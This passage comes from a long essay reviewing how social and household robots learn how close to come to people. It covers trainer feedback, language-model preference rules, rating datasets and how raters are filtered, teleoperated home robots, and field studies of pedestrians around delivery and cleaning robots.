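All these methods need a trainer willing to press, choose, draw or push. Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to do without one. Their robot detected small, mostly unconscious body signals and used them to adjust how close it came, how much it met the person's gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements.

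The robot learned through policy gradient reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it tries slightly different settings and shifts towards those that bring better reactions. If it currently stops at 100 centimetres, it might try 90 and 110, find that the person seems more at ease at 110, and move its setting to 105 before trying again. In a pilot study with twelve people, the robot adapted to individual preferences.

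The friend would probably do best with this kind of robot, because it would treat his step back as feedback. But the robot needs time to adapt. If it starts from the settings it learned with the owner, it will use her preferred distance at first, and the friend may go home before it has learned his. The pilot examined how well the robot adapted to the person in front of it, but not how one participant would have liked settings learned from another.

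Involuntary signals are also easy to misread. If a robot counts stillness as a sign of comfort, it will learn to move even closer to a person who freezes when it comes too close. Politeness misleads the robot in a similar way, and the Amsterdam experiment by Joosse and colleagues suggested that people may be more forgiving of a robot that crowds them than of a person who does.

Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, found that people can feel differently about a robot's approach without acting differently. Their 41 participants sat in a chair and clicked a mouse to stop an approaching humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall, in a room five metres wide and in another half that width. Room size affected how comfortable they said they were and how their pupils responded, but had no detectable effect on where they stopped the robot. A robot that learned only from the clicks would have treated the two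 rooms the same.

Pupil size would be hard to use instead, since it also changes with attention and mental effort. These participants also had a button and instructions to press it as soon as they reached the limit of their comfort. A guest has neither, so his sitting still while the robot approaches is even weaker evidence that he doesn't mind.

### Corrections in plain language

The most recent systems let people tell the robot what they want. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues built one on top of the adjustable policy from 2024 in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026). An AI model describes what the robot's camera sees, including the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether anyone is present. A language model turns the user's remark into a written rule for that kind of situation. A second language model converts the relevant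 rules into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, speed, distance from obstacles and distance from people.

The system does not store who asked for each rule, and if a new remark contradicts an old rule, it deletes the old one. Suppose the owner tells the robot to come closer in the living room, and the next evening her friend asks it to keep away. The room and the lighting are the same and a person is present both times, so his rule would replace hers. The robot would then keep away from the owner too, whereas Nexi would have applied its trainer's preference to the friend. Sethuraman and colleagues recognise that conflicting preferences could cause trouble and suggest that the robot should ask the user before changing its rules, but in a shared home it would also have to decide which user to ask.

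The evaluation of the system had two separate parts. In one, 24 people looked at pictures of rooms, said how a robot should move there, and rated the rules that two language models wrote from their remarks. Their ratings of the rules' interpretability averaged 6.35 and 6.08 out of 7, but no robot used those participants' rules to move.

In the other part, a real robot followed the researchers' instructions. When told to keep as far from people as possible, it increased its average distance from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in a kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 in a supermarket. The paper doesn't report how anyone nearby felt.

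Oddly, the robot's average distance from the person in the kitchen rose to 1.94 metres when the researchers told it to take an efficient route, nearly as much as when they asked for distance. A robot may therefore move away after someone complains without having understood the complaint.

The system is also slow, so a guest who said "too close" would mainly change how the robot behaved around the next guest. It needs about 10 seconds to describe the scene, 6 to update the rules and 3 to set the weights. If it does these one after another, a robot moving at the office speed of 0.23 metres per second travels more than four metres before it reacts, which is longer than its whole route in that experiment.

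A robot can also misinterpret what its user says. *CANINE* (2026), a paper about a robot guide dog for visually impaired people, includes instructions for a language model that adjusts the robot after remarks such as "too close" or "too far". Under these instructions, the only distance the model can adjust is the robot's distance from a door. If a user said "too close" because the robot was crowding her legs, the model might move it away from the door rather than away from her.

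Other researchers do describe what they store as one person's preference. For *Pack It My Way* (2026), Kotapati, Gao and Lin had 12 people correct a robot arm as it packed a box, either by speaking to the software or by guiding a human expert who steered the arm. Speaking to the software worked about as well as guiding the expert in two of the three kinds of task. The paper calls the result a resident-specific preference, although the record it describes contains a type of preference, a reference object, a direction and a distance, but not the resident's name. No name was needed because each session had only one resident. The designers also decided in advance what distances "tightly" and "loosely" stood for.

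### How the trainer's habits shape the result

Two owners who want the same distance can end up with robots that keep different distances. Suppose the tea robot learns like Nexi. When it first stops within a metre of its owner, she is so relieved that she praises it for staying at 80 centimetres. The robot now predicts a positive score for staying there. If she has never scored a step forward from that close, it predicts a score near zero for moving forward, so it stays at 80 centimetres from then on.

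Knox and colleagues rely on the trainer to punish a robot that is stuck in this way until it tries something else. An owner who doesn't like to criticise may never do that. Her robot will keep the first distance she praised, while a stricter owner's robot will go on to find the one its owner likes best. The two robots will then behave differently around guests because of how their owners give praise, which has nothing to do with personal space.

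Trainers also tend to judge a learner partly by its recent performance, so they may praise a stop in the first week but not in the fourth. A policy whose only inputs are distance and angle has no information about the week, so it averages the scores.

Fatigue is another concern. Teaching Nexi just to approach the prop took 27 minutes of active training. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, watching both recordings at normal speed for each of the 1,500 comparisons would take 12.5 hours, and they needed two such sets. Shared equally, that is 2.5 hours per rater. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the raters became less careful towards the end.

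Designers try to get more out of each lesson, which can also magnify its mistakes. In the virtual reality trial, de Heuvel and colleagues turned every drawn path into 15 slightly shifted ones because people have limited patience, so a carelessly drawn path would count 15 times. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, studied how a learner's behaviour could draw more and better feedback from its trainer. Knox and colleagues mention evidence that trainers give a different amount of feedback when they can see how confident the learner is or how well it has done. A designer can therefore influence what an owner teaches by choosing what the app shows her.

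People's habit of scoring the whole experience is the hardest to correct for. The owner may give a 9 out of 10 because the tea was hot. In trials by Koay and colleagues, people let a robot come closer when they needed to reach its tray, and a robot that learned from those visits would come just as close when it had nothing to deliver.

Gao and colleagues found that people also responded to the robot's posture, stopping it 31 to 36 centimetres farther away when it held its arms straight out than when its arms were down. An owner who teaches a robot while it holds out a cup on a tray is therefore reacting to the cup, the arms and the distance together. If the robot's policy takes only distance as input, the robot will learn from her reactions as if they were all about distance.

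Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this problem. Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots*, used 2,964 samples from 60 people who followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. They warn that a model might link high competence ratings with people standing close to the robot, although moving someone closer might not improve their opinion. Their own model treats people's movement as a result of how competent the robot seems. If owners likewise stay near a robot because they already like it, a robot that mistakes closeness for the cause will move closer to a stranger to make him like it.

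### Who tried out the result

The table covers the trials in which distance from a person was part of what the robot learned. It leaves out the early work with Nexi.

| Trial | Who supplied the feedback | What the robot takes in about a person | Who tried the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsunaga and colleagues | 12 participants, through body signals | Body signals | The same participants |
| de Heuvel and colleagues, drawn paths | 24 users | Distance, angle, body direction | The same 24, each with their own controllers |
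| de Heuvel and colleagues, depth camera | The researchers | Distance, angle, whether anyone is in view | No users |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 raters and the researchers | Position and direction | 10 walkers, possibly including raters |
| Sethuraman and colleagues | 24 people commenting on pictures; the researchers for the real robot | Whether anyone is present, and how far away | No ratings of the robot's driving |

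None of these trials had one person train the robot and another judge whether it came too close. This is understandable, since the researchers wanted to know whether a robot could learn a preference at all, and the person who holds the preference is the obvious judge of that. But a robot that has learned its owner's preference perfectly may still keep the wrong distance from everyone else in the house, and these trials would not have revealed that.

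A robot that could tell people apart would still need a default for someone it has never met. Huang, Doğan and Gunes (2026), in *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems*, suggest borrowing from the software that recommends films and products, which has the same problem with every new customer. They distinguish preferences that most people share, preferences typical of a group, and preferences of an individual. With a new user, a robot can start from the first two and refine its behaviour as it gets feedback. The paper doesn't include a trial.

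Knowing a visitor's group doesn't help much with distance, because country, age and gender have been poor predictors of how much room he wants in the surveys and experiments so far. Huang and colleagues also note that a system can infer what groups, and people in general, prefer by combining individual preferences. That may work for a film service with millions of customers, but in a home where one person gives nearly all the feedback, the combined preference will mostly be hers.

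## The people behind the training data

The tea robot already kept a metre and a half from people when its owner unpacked it. It may have learned that distance from raters, or from operators, who drive a robot by remote control while it records their commands. If the owner's lessons apply only to the owner, the robot will still keep that distance from the visiting friend.

### How many raters there are, and where they live

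The SocNav1 dataset contains 9,280 ratings of how much a robot disturbs the people in a room, and 12 people supplied all of them in two weeks. *SocNav1* (Manso, Núñez and colleagues, 2019) describes the raters as native middle-class residents of Spain, aged 22 to 45. Three were researchers on the project and nine were computer science students.

Three of the twelve raters gave 5,522 of the ratings, and the other nine gave 3,758. The article doesn't say that the three busiest raters were the researchers, but the numbers match. If they were, the people who designed the dataset also supplied about 60% of its ratings.

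SocNav2, its successor, had even fewer raters. *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) reports 13,406 samples scored by six people.

MannersDB+ drew on many more people. It has 9,238 ratings of simulated living rooms. In each, a person scored nine robot actions, such as vacuuming or carrying drinks, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) counts 444 raters. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of people as 9,238, probably by mistake, since that is also the number of ratings.

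It is unclear where the 444 people live. Ozbey and colleagues don't name any countries, and *Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2022) describes the raters of the original, smaller MannersDB only as a varied group of English speakers, who could live in many countries.

SocNavData2026 covers whole robot journeys rather than single moments. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues recorded each rater's country of residence but don't report how many raters lived in each country (*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, 2025).

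| Dataset | Raters | Ratings | Ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocNav1 | 12 | 9,280 | 773 |
| SocNav2 | 6 | 13,406 | 2,234 |
| MannersDB+ | 444 | 9,238 | 21 |
| SocNavData2026 | 22, out of 49 | 4,402, out of 6,481 | 200 |

A dozen raters can easily differ from the population they come from. If $w_u$ is the share of the ratings that come from rater $u$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of preferences between people, the average over all ratings has a standard error of roughly

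$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_u w_u^2}$$

Suppose people's preferred distances have a standard deviation of 42 centimetres, the earlier estimate for human strangers. If twelve people each contributed an equal share of the data, their average would typically differ from the average for everyone like them by about 12 centimetres. With the unequal shares in SocNav1, this error is about 16 centimetres, as large as the typical difference between two countries. With equal shares from 444 people, it is 2 centimetres, but a larger group doesn't correct the error from failing to recruit some kinds of people.

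### What the raters saw and were told

Manso and colleagues showed their raters a plan of a room, with the robot in red and the people in blue. The raters moved a slider from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (perfect). The researchers invited them to express how they thought they would feel, but also gave them written guidelines, according to which a robot disturbs people more the closer it is to them, a collision scores 0, and shorter distances are acceptable in small, crowded rooms.

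A robot trained on SocNav1 will learn to keep away from people, but the ratings don't show how much of that came from the raters and how much from their instructions. The researchers could have found out by having some raters score the same rooms without the instructions. Raters could also skip any room they were unsure about, so the dataset probably contains too few of the cases where good manners are hardest to define.

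The researchers collected ratings instead of copying the behaviour of pedestrians partly because they thought people generally expect a robot to stay farther away than a person would. The Hertfordshire experiments, in which many adults walked right up to the robot, don't support this very well. If the researchers did supply most of the ratings, their belief may have shaped the dataset through both the guidelines and their own scores.

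MannersDB's raters instead judged how socially appropriate a robot's action was, so their scores come closer to a norm. They looked at a picture of the scene and rated most actions as more appropriate the farther the robot was from the nearest person.

The exception was starting a conversation, which raters found most appropriate when the robot was inside Hall's intimate zone and less appropriate the farther away it stood. This surprised Tjomsland and colleagues, because earlier research had led them to expect a low score in the intimate zone and a peak in the personal zone. Perhaps a robot pictured close to someone looks as if it is about to talk. A household robot that learned from these scores might come within 45 centimetres of a guest before saying hello, even though the raters never had a robot that close to them.

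### Averaging away disagreement

Raters often disagree about the same scene. In SocNav1, Manso and colleagues compared three raters on 522 shared scenes using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.61 and 0.71 for each pair of raters. Each rater also scored 200 scenes twice, and kappa for the two sets of scores was between 0.76 and 0.84. Some of the disagreement between raters therefore came from their own inconsistency, but some was a real difference of opinion, even though all three had read the same guidelines.

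The raters of MannersDB agreed much less. A dozen or more people scored every scene, and Tjomsland and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation, here the share of variation in scores that lies between scenes. It was 0.32 for vacuuming in the area around the robot and 0.05 for carrying drinks, which is the tea robot's job. About 95% of the variation in the drink-carrying scores therefore depended on who was rating, or on chance.

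Tjomsland and colleagues suggest that carrying drinks is less intrusive than vacuuming and harder to judge. The figure could be low even if raters gave similar answers. If nearly everyone finds it acceptable to carry drinks in any room, ratings hardly differ between scenes, and small differences between raters make up most of the variation.

Developers usually average the scores for each scene. If $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation for single ratings, the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of

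$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

MannersDB+ has only about three ratings per scene. If its raters agree as much as those of the original dataset, and two separate groups of three people scored the same scenes, the correlation between the groups' average ratings would be about 0.58 for vacuuming and 0.13 for carrying drinks.

In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless average these ratings, and similar ones for offices. They call the results ground truth, the usual term for the correct answers a model should learn. They want a robot to learn new places one after another without forgetting the old ones. It might learn, for example, that serving food is fine in a crowded living room but disruptive in a meeting. The system can learn different norms for different rooms, but it applies the same norms to everyone in a room.

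GRACE, a system by Doğan and colleagues, sorts scenes by how much the raters' scores varied. Where people tend to agree, it uses a language model's estimate of what is appropriate. Where they don't, it adjusts the estimate using a person's explanation, for example that there is a child next to the robot. One category of explanation is whether the robot is too close. This would suit the friend if the robot asked him for an explanation, though one author chose the categories after reading a sample of 100 entries.

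### Removing raters who disagree with the group

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues went further than averaging and removed some raters. They wanted to build a model, SN26, that uses a robot's whole journey to predict the score people would give it. They hope that, with more data, such a model will become the standard way to compare robots, and they suggest using it to train robots as well. The choice of raters could then affect many robots whose designers never ran a survey.

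Their 49 participants watched overhead videos of real and simulated journeys and scored them from 0 (extremely bad) to 1 (extremely good). Every survey included the same 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice. The researchers couldn't check the consistency of the 15 people who hadn't answered all the control questions, so they first removed them, leaving 34 participants.

They then measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily:

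$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often one set of answers has grade $i$ where the other has grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen if the two sets were unrelated. A difference of two grades counts four times as much as a difference of one.

The researchers calculated the average answer to each control question using only raters whose agreement with themselves was above 0.4. They then removed anyone whose agreement with themselves was below 0.1 or whose agreement with the average was below 0.2. Eight people failed the first test and six failed the second, but only 12 were removed, so two must have failed both. Four of the 34 were therefore removed only because they disagreed with the group.

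All of these thresholds are low. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues explain that with only five repeated questions, a small slip could make a careful rater look inconsistent, so a strict test would have removed too many people. They say the procedure makes the data more reliable and representative by filtering out "erratic and atypical ratings".

Removing raters who disagree with the group makes the data more reliable if they are erratic, but less representative if they have atypical preferences. Suppose a robot passes farther from a person in each of five videos, and the group grades the videos 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A rater who doesn't mind a robot passing close by gives every video a 4. Her kappa with the group is 0, the same as if she had answered at random. That is below the cutoff of 0.2, so the researchers remove her, although she has a clear opinion about distance.

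A real rater with unusual views on distance would be more likely to stay. The videos also differ in whether the robot hits someone or reaches its goal, and she would probably agree with the others about that. To fall below 0.2, she would have to disagree with the group about much more than distance. The four people may just have been careless in a consistent way, for instance by misreading the slider.

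It's unclear from the paper whether the four removed raters were careless or had an unusual norm. Self-agreement of just over 0.1 is hardly better than chance, so passing that test doesn't prove that a rater has a stable opinion. Asking the four to score the control videos again would help, since raters with an unusual norm would repeat their earlier scores and careless ones wouldn't. The researchers could also check whether the removed raters tended to come from the same countries. If they did, the filter would have mistaken a minority norm for noise and removed it.

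Even among the 22 who stayed, individual raters differ from the average. SN26's average error was 0.05 when measured against the group's mean score on the control questions, and 0.16 when measured against individual ratings on other journeys. The videos were different, so the two errors aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the model predicts the group much better than any one person.

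The designers also made choices that the raters' scores could not change. During training, their software randomly mirrors journeys and keeps the score unchanged, so SN26 learns to rate passing on the left and passing on the right as equally polite. Marpally, Wang and colleagues note in *ACME* (2026) that people tend to keep right in Spain and Germany and left in Japan and Singapore. If raters from these countries had scored the two sides differently, mirroring would have erased the difference.

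SN26 also received distance ratings from a language model as an input. For every task description, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate, from 0 to 100, how far the robot should keep from people compared with other tasks. SN26 learned how to use these ratings from the human scores. When the researchers removed the ratings along with other estimates of risk, the average error rose only from 0.160 to 0.161, so the language model's ratings had little influence here.

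### Predicting each rater separately

Ozbey and colleagues keep the disagreement and try to predict it. Their system, StARS, puts into practice the idea of borrowing from film recommendations. It treats raters as viewers and scenes as films. From a person's other ratings and other people's ratings of the same scene, it predicts the score that person $u$ would give to action $a$ in scene $i$:

$$\hat{y}_{u,i,a} = \left(p_u \odot \bar{q}_i + h_i\right)^{\top} r_a + b_u + b_i + b$$

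Here $p_u$ is a list of numbers representing the person's taste, and $r_a$ is a similar list for the action. The list $h_i$ describes the scene from its visible features, such as how many people are present and how far away they are, and $\bar{q}_i$ adds to it information from the scene's ratings. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The remaining terms are single numbers for how generously the person scores ($b_u$), how favourably people score the scene ($b_i$) and the overall level of the scores ($b$).

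For illustration, suppose each list has only one entry and the scores run from 1 to 5. The robot is considering whether to carry a drink into the living room, with $\bar{q}_i = 0.5$, $h_i = 0.4$, $r_a = 1$, $b_i = 0.1$ and $b = 3.2$. The owner's ratings have given her $p_u = 1.2$ and $b_u = 0.3$. Her predicted score is

$$(1.2 \times 0.5 + 0.4) \times 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 3.2 = 4.6$$

Her friend has never rated anything. If the designer sets his personal terms to zero, the formula shrinks to

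$$\hat{y}_{i,a} = h_i^{\top} r_a + b_i + b = 0.4 + 0.1 + 3.2 = 3.7$$

With his personal terms set to zero, the formula gives the friend 3.7 whether he would have given the robot a 5 or a 1, because everything left in it comes from other people's ratings. The designer has to set those terms to zero deliberately, because the software starts everyone's personal terms at random values and only that person's ratings correct them. The designer could also reasonably start with the average of all the raters' terms, but that average would still come from people other than the friend.

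The owner's ratings can also affect his score. When StARS learns from a rating, it adjusts the personal terms and also the terms for the scene and the action, which all users share. If the robot kept learning this way at home, the owner's ratings would gradually shift the shared terms towards her taste. A designer could prevent this by freezing the shared terms before selling the robot, so that the owner's ratings changed only $p_u$ and $b_u$.

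Modelling individual raters improved the predictions for MannersDB+. The correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.31 to 0.57 in the best of five models, and by a similar amount in the other four. Squaring the best model's correlations suggests that the scene alone accounted for about a tenth of the variation in scores, and the scene and the rater together for about a third.

The gains on SocNav1 were much smaller, with the best model's correlation rising from 0.92 to 0.94. The scenes range from an empty room to a collision, and the raters had guidelines for scoring both, so there was less disagreement to predict. Manners would look nearly universal in SocNav1 to anyone who didn't know about those guidelines.

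Ozbey and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement comes from $b_u$ alone. A generous rater may give every action a 4 where a strict one gives a 3, although both would choose the same action. Since $b_u$ raises the scores of all actions by nearly the same amount, it makes the predictions more accurate but rarely changes what the robot does. The gain in correlation therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how much better the robot would behave.

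The test also provides little evidence of how well StARS would work for someone new, like the friend. Ozbey and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the ratings for testing and trained StARS on the rest. They split the data by rating, not by person, so a typical MannersDB+ rater had about 17 ratings in the training data and 4 in the test. The results show that StARS can predict more ratings from people it already has ratings from. To test it on new people, the researchers would have to leave all of some raters' ratings out of the training data, then give StARS one of those ratings, then two, and so on.

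Accuracy rose fastest when the system had few ratings, which suggests that a few answers from a guest might be enough to help. Huang and colleagues list interviews among the ways to start with a new user, so the robot could ask the friend where he wants it to stop. Ozbey and colleagues suggest that a robot in use could update a person's terms from corrections and interruptions instead of scores. The friend's step back could count as a correction if the robot can tell who he is.

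### Operators as teachers of manners

Operators teach a robot by driving it themselves. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) collected 8.7 hours of such demonstrations at the University of Texas at Austin for *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*. Four people, including the paper's first two authors, used a joystick to drive a four-legged robot and a wheeled one through crowds of mostly students and staff. A robot that copies the recordings learns what these four people considered polite on one campus.

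The operators seem to have had recognisable styles. Karnan and colleagues took 16 drives by two of them along the same road, trained a neural network on 12, and tested whether it could identify the driver from ten-second pieces of the other four. It was right 74% of the time. Karnan and colleagues conclude that there is more than one socially acceptable way to drive. However, the network also received data about the surroundings, so it may have relied on how crowded the road was on a particular day rather than on the operator's style.

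If the drivers' styles do differ, a robot that copies both can end up doing something neither would do, because the copying rule described earlier averages their demonstrations. If one driver always passes people at 60 centimetres and the other at 140, a robot that doesn't know who was driving learns to pass at a metre. If one swerves left around a pedestrian and the other swerves right, the average is to steer straight ahead, toward the pedestrian.

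For *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023) collected 20 hours of recordings without using a robot. Thirteen people wore sensors and walked about 100 kilometres through public places. A robot trained on these recordings learns how a person walks around others, and its designers have to assume that people want a robot to move around them in the same way.

Operators, like raters, can be given instructions. The ACME dataset comes from eight teams in five countries, using seven types of robot. Marpally and colleagues asked all the operators to choose a destination before setting off and to stay as far from the robot as was safe, so that pedestrians would believe it was driving itself. The distance rule doesn't apply to the suitcase-shaped robots, which the operator holds. In SCAND, the operator walked about two metres behind the robot, so some pedestrians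 may have been making room for the operator.

The guidelines also gave the robot three set phrases to use at sites in Singapore, Spain and Japan: "Excuse me", "Attention, robot here" and "Please give way". Marpally and colleagues wanted the robots to behave uniformly across the dataset, which makes it easier to compare how pedestrians in different countries respond. But they also want robots to learn local ways of communicating, and a robot can't learn from ACME how a polite person in Tokyo would ask someone to move if the operator could use only these phrases.

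The operators also chose which recordings to keep. They were instructed to discard a drive if the robot malfunctioned or a pedestrian came up to talk to them. This keeps the data clean, but it may exclude some of the people who were curious about the robot or objected to it. The dataset covers five countries, but seven of its eight sites are university campuses and the other is a science museum, so it doesn't show how to approach someone sitting at home.

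### Who teaches the robots on sale

Operators who control robots in people's homes might fill that gap. One such robot is NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid from 1X. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that NEO was already on sale but that an operator in a virtual reality headset controlled it. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, says that it will reach American homes at the end of 2026 and that operators will control it at first.

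Remote operators train the robots as well as doing tasks the software can't yet do. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, owners of 1X's NEO schedule sessions in which an operator does the harder chores, and the robot's neural network learns from these sessions. The Jerusalem Post adds that owners who want NEO to learn complex tasks must let the operator see their home through its cameras. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, also tells customers that most tasks will need remote operation to train its robots.

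An operator who remotely controls a robot to bring its owner tea has to decide how close the robot should come. A network trained on the operator's demonstrations could learn that distance along with the movements for carrying the cup, even if nobody intended to teach it. The operator sees the owner through a camera and can't feel crowded by the robot, so the distance may depend more on what makes the cup easy to hand over than on what either of them would consider polite.

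NEO also learns from video. 1X describes a system, built around a video model, that lets the robot work out actions for itself. The people in that model's training videos could also influence NEO through how they stand and move around each other, but they are even harder to identify than the operators.

Owners also contribute to the shared software. In published answers to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says it uses data from real tasks to build NEO's "base intelligence" and improve its abilities and safety. The company says it doesn't sell the data or use it to profile owners, and that owners can opt out.

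The company says it builds no profile, which is reassuring for privacy, but where an owner's preference goes instead matters for the manners robots learn. If her preference for 50 centimetres went into the base intelligence, it could affect the default distance in strangers' homes. The statement doesn't rule out that her own robot also remembers what she likes, since companies usually mean something else by a profile.

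As 1X words it, the right to opt out belongs to the customer. If the friend steps back from his cup while an operator is driving the robot, whether his reaction becomes training data may depend on a setting the owner chose before the friend arrived.

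## Observations of pedestrians, visitors and other bystanders

In the robot recordings, cameras captured where pedestrians walked, but the pedestrians never rated anything. Such recordings show how much room people leave when nobody has asked them to think about it. Researchers have also spent weeks watching robots in streets, hospitals and offices, among people who, much like a friend visiting a robot's owner, had no say in whether the robot was there.

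### How people pass one another

The ACME dataset by Marpally and colleagues includes 43.5 hours of video from overhead cameras. Software traced about 72,000 walking paths in the footage, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand. The Spanish site had no overhead camera, so the paths come from the other seven sites, which are in four countries.

| Site | Country | Hours of overhead video | Walking paths |
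|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore | Singapore | 10.0 | 31,848 |
| Miraikan science museum | Japan | 12.4 | 21,322 |
| Keio University | Japan | 3.8 | 5,095 |
| University of Bonn | Germany | 7.3 | 4,892 |
| University of Michigan | United States | 5.1 | 3,728 |
| George Mason University | United States | 2.3 | 3,186 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 2.7 | 1,987 |

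Nearly three-quarters of the paths come from the Singapore campus and the Japanese museum. A robot that learned from all the paths at once would mostly learn how people walk in those two places.

Marpally and colleagues looked at every pair of moving people who came within four metres of each other, and noted where each person was when the two were closest. People in Germany and the United States overwhelmingly passed on the right. In Japan and Singapore, where cars drive on the left, people tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but the preference was weaker in narrow corridors.

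This is better evidence for an American keep-right norm than the collision experiment by Xiao and colleagues, in which the effect of side could have been due to chance. It also shows that a single built-in rule won't work everywhere. Science News' *The rise of respectful robots* describes a knee-high robot from MIT that keeps right and overtakes on the left. In an open square in Singapore, this robot would often choose the same side as an oncoming pedestrian.

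The distances between people varied much less from country to country. In open areas, the average gap in front of a person was similar at every site, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. In corridors, the average gap was closer to 2.5 metres at the American sites and in Singapore. In the 42-country survey, by contrast, the average distance people wanted from a stranger ranged from about 0.8 to 1.4 metres.

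### Why the distances look so similar

The recordings and the survey contradict each other less than these figures suggest. Germany and the United States were next to each other in the survey's ranking, so there was little reason to expect much difference between Bonn and Michigan. ACME has no overhead-camera recordings from the countries at either end of the ranking.

The four-metre limit also shrinks any difference there is. Suppose people in some country never pass closer than $m$ metres, and their closest approaches are spread evenly between $m$ and the limit. The average gap is then

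$$\bar{d} = \frac{m + 4}{2}$$

If $m$ is 0.5 in one country and 1 in another, the averages are 2.25 and 2.5 metres, so a real difference of 50 centimetres appears as 25. The range from Argentina to Romania would shrink in the same way, from 60 centimetres to 30. Real crowds don't spread out this evenly, but any average that includes people four metres away will hide some of the differences at around one metre.

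The gap in front of a walker is also an odd measure of personal space. Two people who walk towards each other and pass are closest when side by side, so the closest point is in front mainly when one person follows another or cuts across. Marpally and colleagues link the many close encounters at the front and back in crowded places to people following each other in lanes. The definition also counts friends walking together as well as strangers, although in the survey, who the other person was mattered at least as much as the country.

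Walking past somebody is also different from talking to them. The survey asked how close a person should stop for a conversation, which may last for minutes, while two pedestrians are close for about a second. Marpally and colleagues restricted this analysis to people who averaged more than half a metre per second, which excludes nearly everyone who was standing and talking. The tea robot stops in front of a seated person and waits for him to take a cup, so its task is more like having a conversation than walking past.

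Crowding clearly affects the distances people keep, regardless of their preferences. At the Singapore campus, the museum and the University of Michigan, people left less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas. National differences can't explain this, because the comparison is within each site. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing differences in side distance between countries to culture, since one site's "narrow" corridor may be wider than another's.

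Six of the seven sites with overhead cameras are campuses, and students in different countries may behave more alike than older people do. Even so, the side on which people pass each other differs among the campuses. Frontal distances in the museum's open areas also resemble those on the campuses, which is weak evidence that the similarity in distances isn't due only to observing students.

The remaining possibility is that people don't keep the distance they say they prefer. Marking a distance on a drawing is easy, but a pedestrian who insisted on a metre of clearance in a busy corridor would have trouble getting to class. ACME can't show how large this effect is, because nobody asked the pedestrians what distance they preferred. Researchers could measure it by stopping some pedestrians just after the cameras had recorded them and asking them to mark their preferred distance on the survey's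 drawing.

The situation and the measurement method could therefore produce similar averages even if national preferences differ as much as they do in the survey. The recordings are more useful for passing side, where two people have only two options and need to choose the same one. A robot can learn the local side from a few hours of video, but not how close to come when it brings someone a cup of tea.

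Differences between places do affect how well software predicts where people will walk. Marpally and colleagues tested a recent model, MoFlow, which had learned from two older collections of pedestrian recordings. Given 3.2 seconds of a person's path, it made 20 predictions of the next 4.8 seconds. The best prediction was off by 21 centimetres on average in the older collections and by 54 centimetres for moving people in ACME. The museum visitors and the crowds may explain the larger error just as well as nationality does. Either way, a robot that mispredicts a pedestrian's position by half a metre can't keep a precise distance from her.

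### Making way for a robot

The overhead analysis covers people's distances from each other, but not from robots. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, studied both by walking beside commercial delivery robots for a week in each of two Seoul districts. The robots were about 72 centimetres tall and had been running for more than a year, so they were no longer a novelty.

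People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside for anyone. When somebody was in the way, the robot sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request to let it pass. It did this only for people, and made no sound when a banner, a parcel, a dog or another delivery robot blocked its path. The robots' software evidently distinguished people from objects, but used the distinction to get people to move.

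Cheon and Shin observed that pedestrians kept a clear distance from one another but often none from the robots. People patted the robots, played with their antennas and opened the food compartments of those parked outside restaurants. This resembles the Hertfordshire experiments, in which many adults walked right up to the robot. But a person who pats a parked robot has chosen when and how to approach it, and may still object when a robot drives up to him. Cheon and Shin did not measure distances, so their fieldwork gives no figures for how close people come to robots or let robots come to them.

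Office workers on their way to lunch called the robot an obstruction or ignored it, but within an hour or so, some of those returning found it endearing and patted it. Street cleaners, couriers and other outdoor workers mostly weren't bothered by it.

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two floor-cleaning robots for six hours at a large European airport. In one scene, three people are queuing at a café when a robot heads for the space between the first and second. The man in front steps forward and the two women behind him step back to let it through. The robot stops and turns slightly from side to side. The second person makes the gap even bigger, but the robot turns away and goes around the queue, and the third person has to get out of its way.

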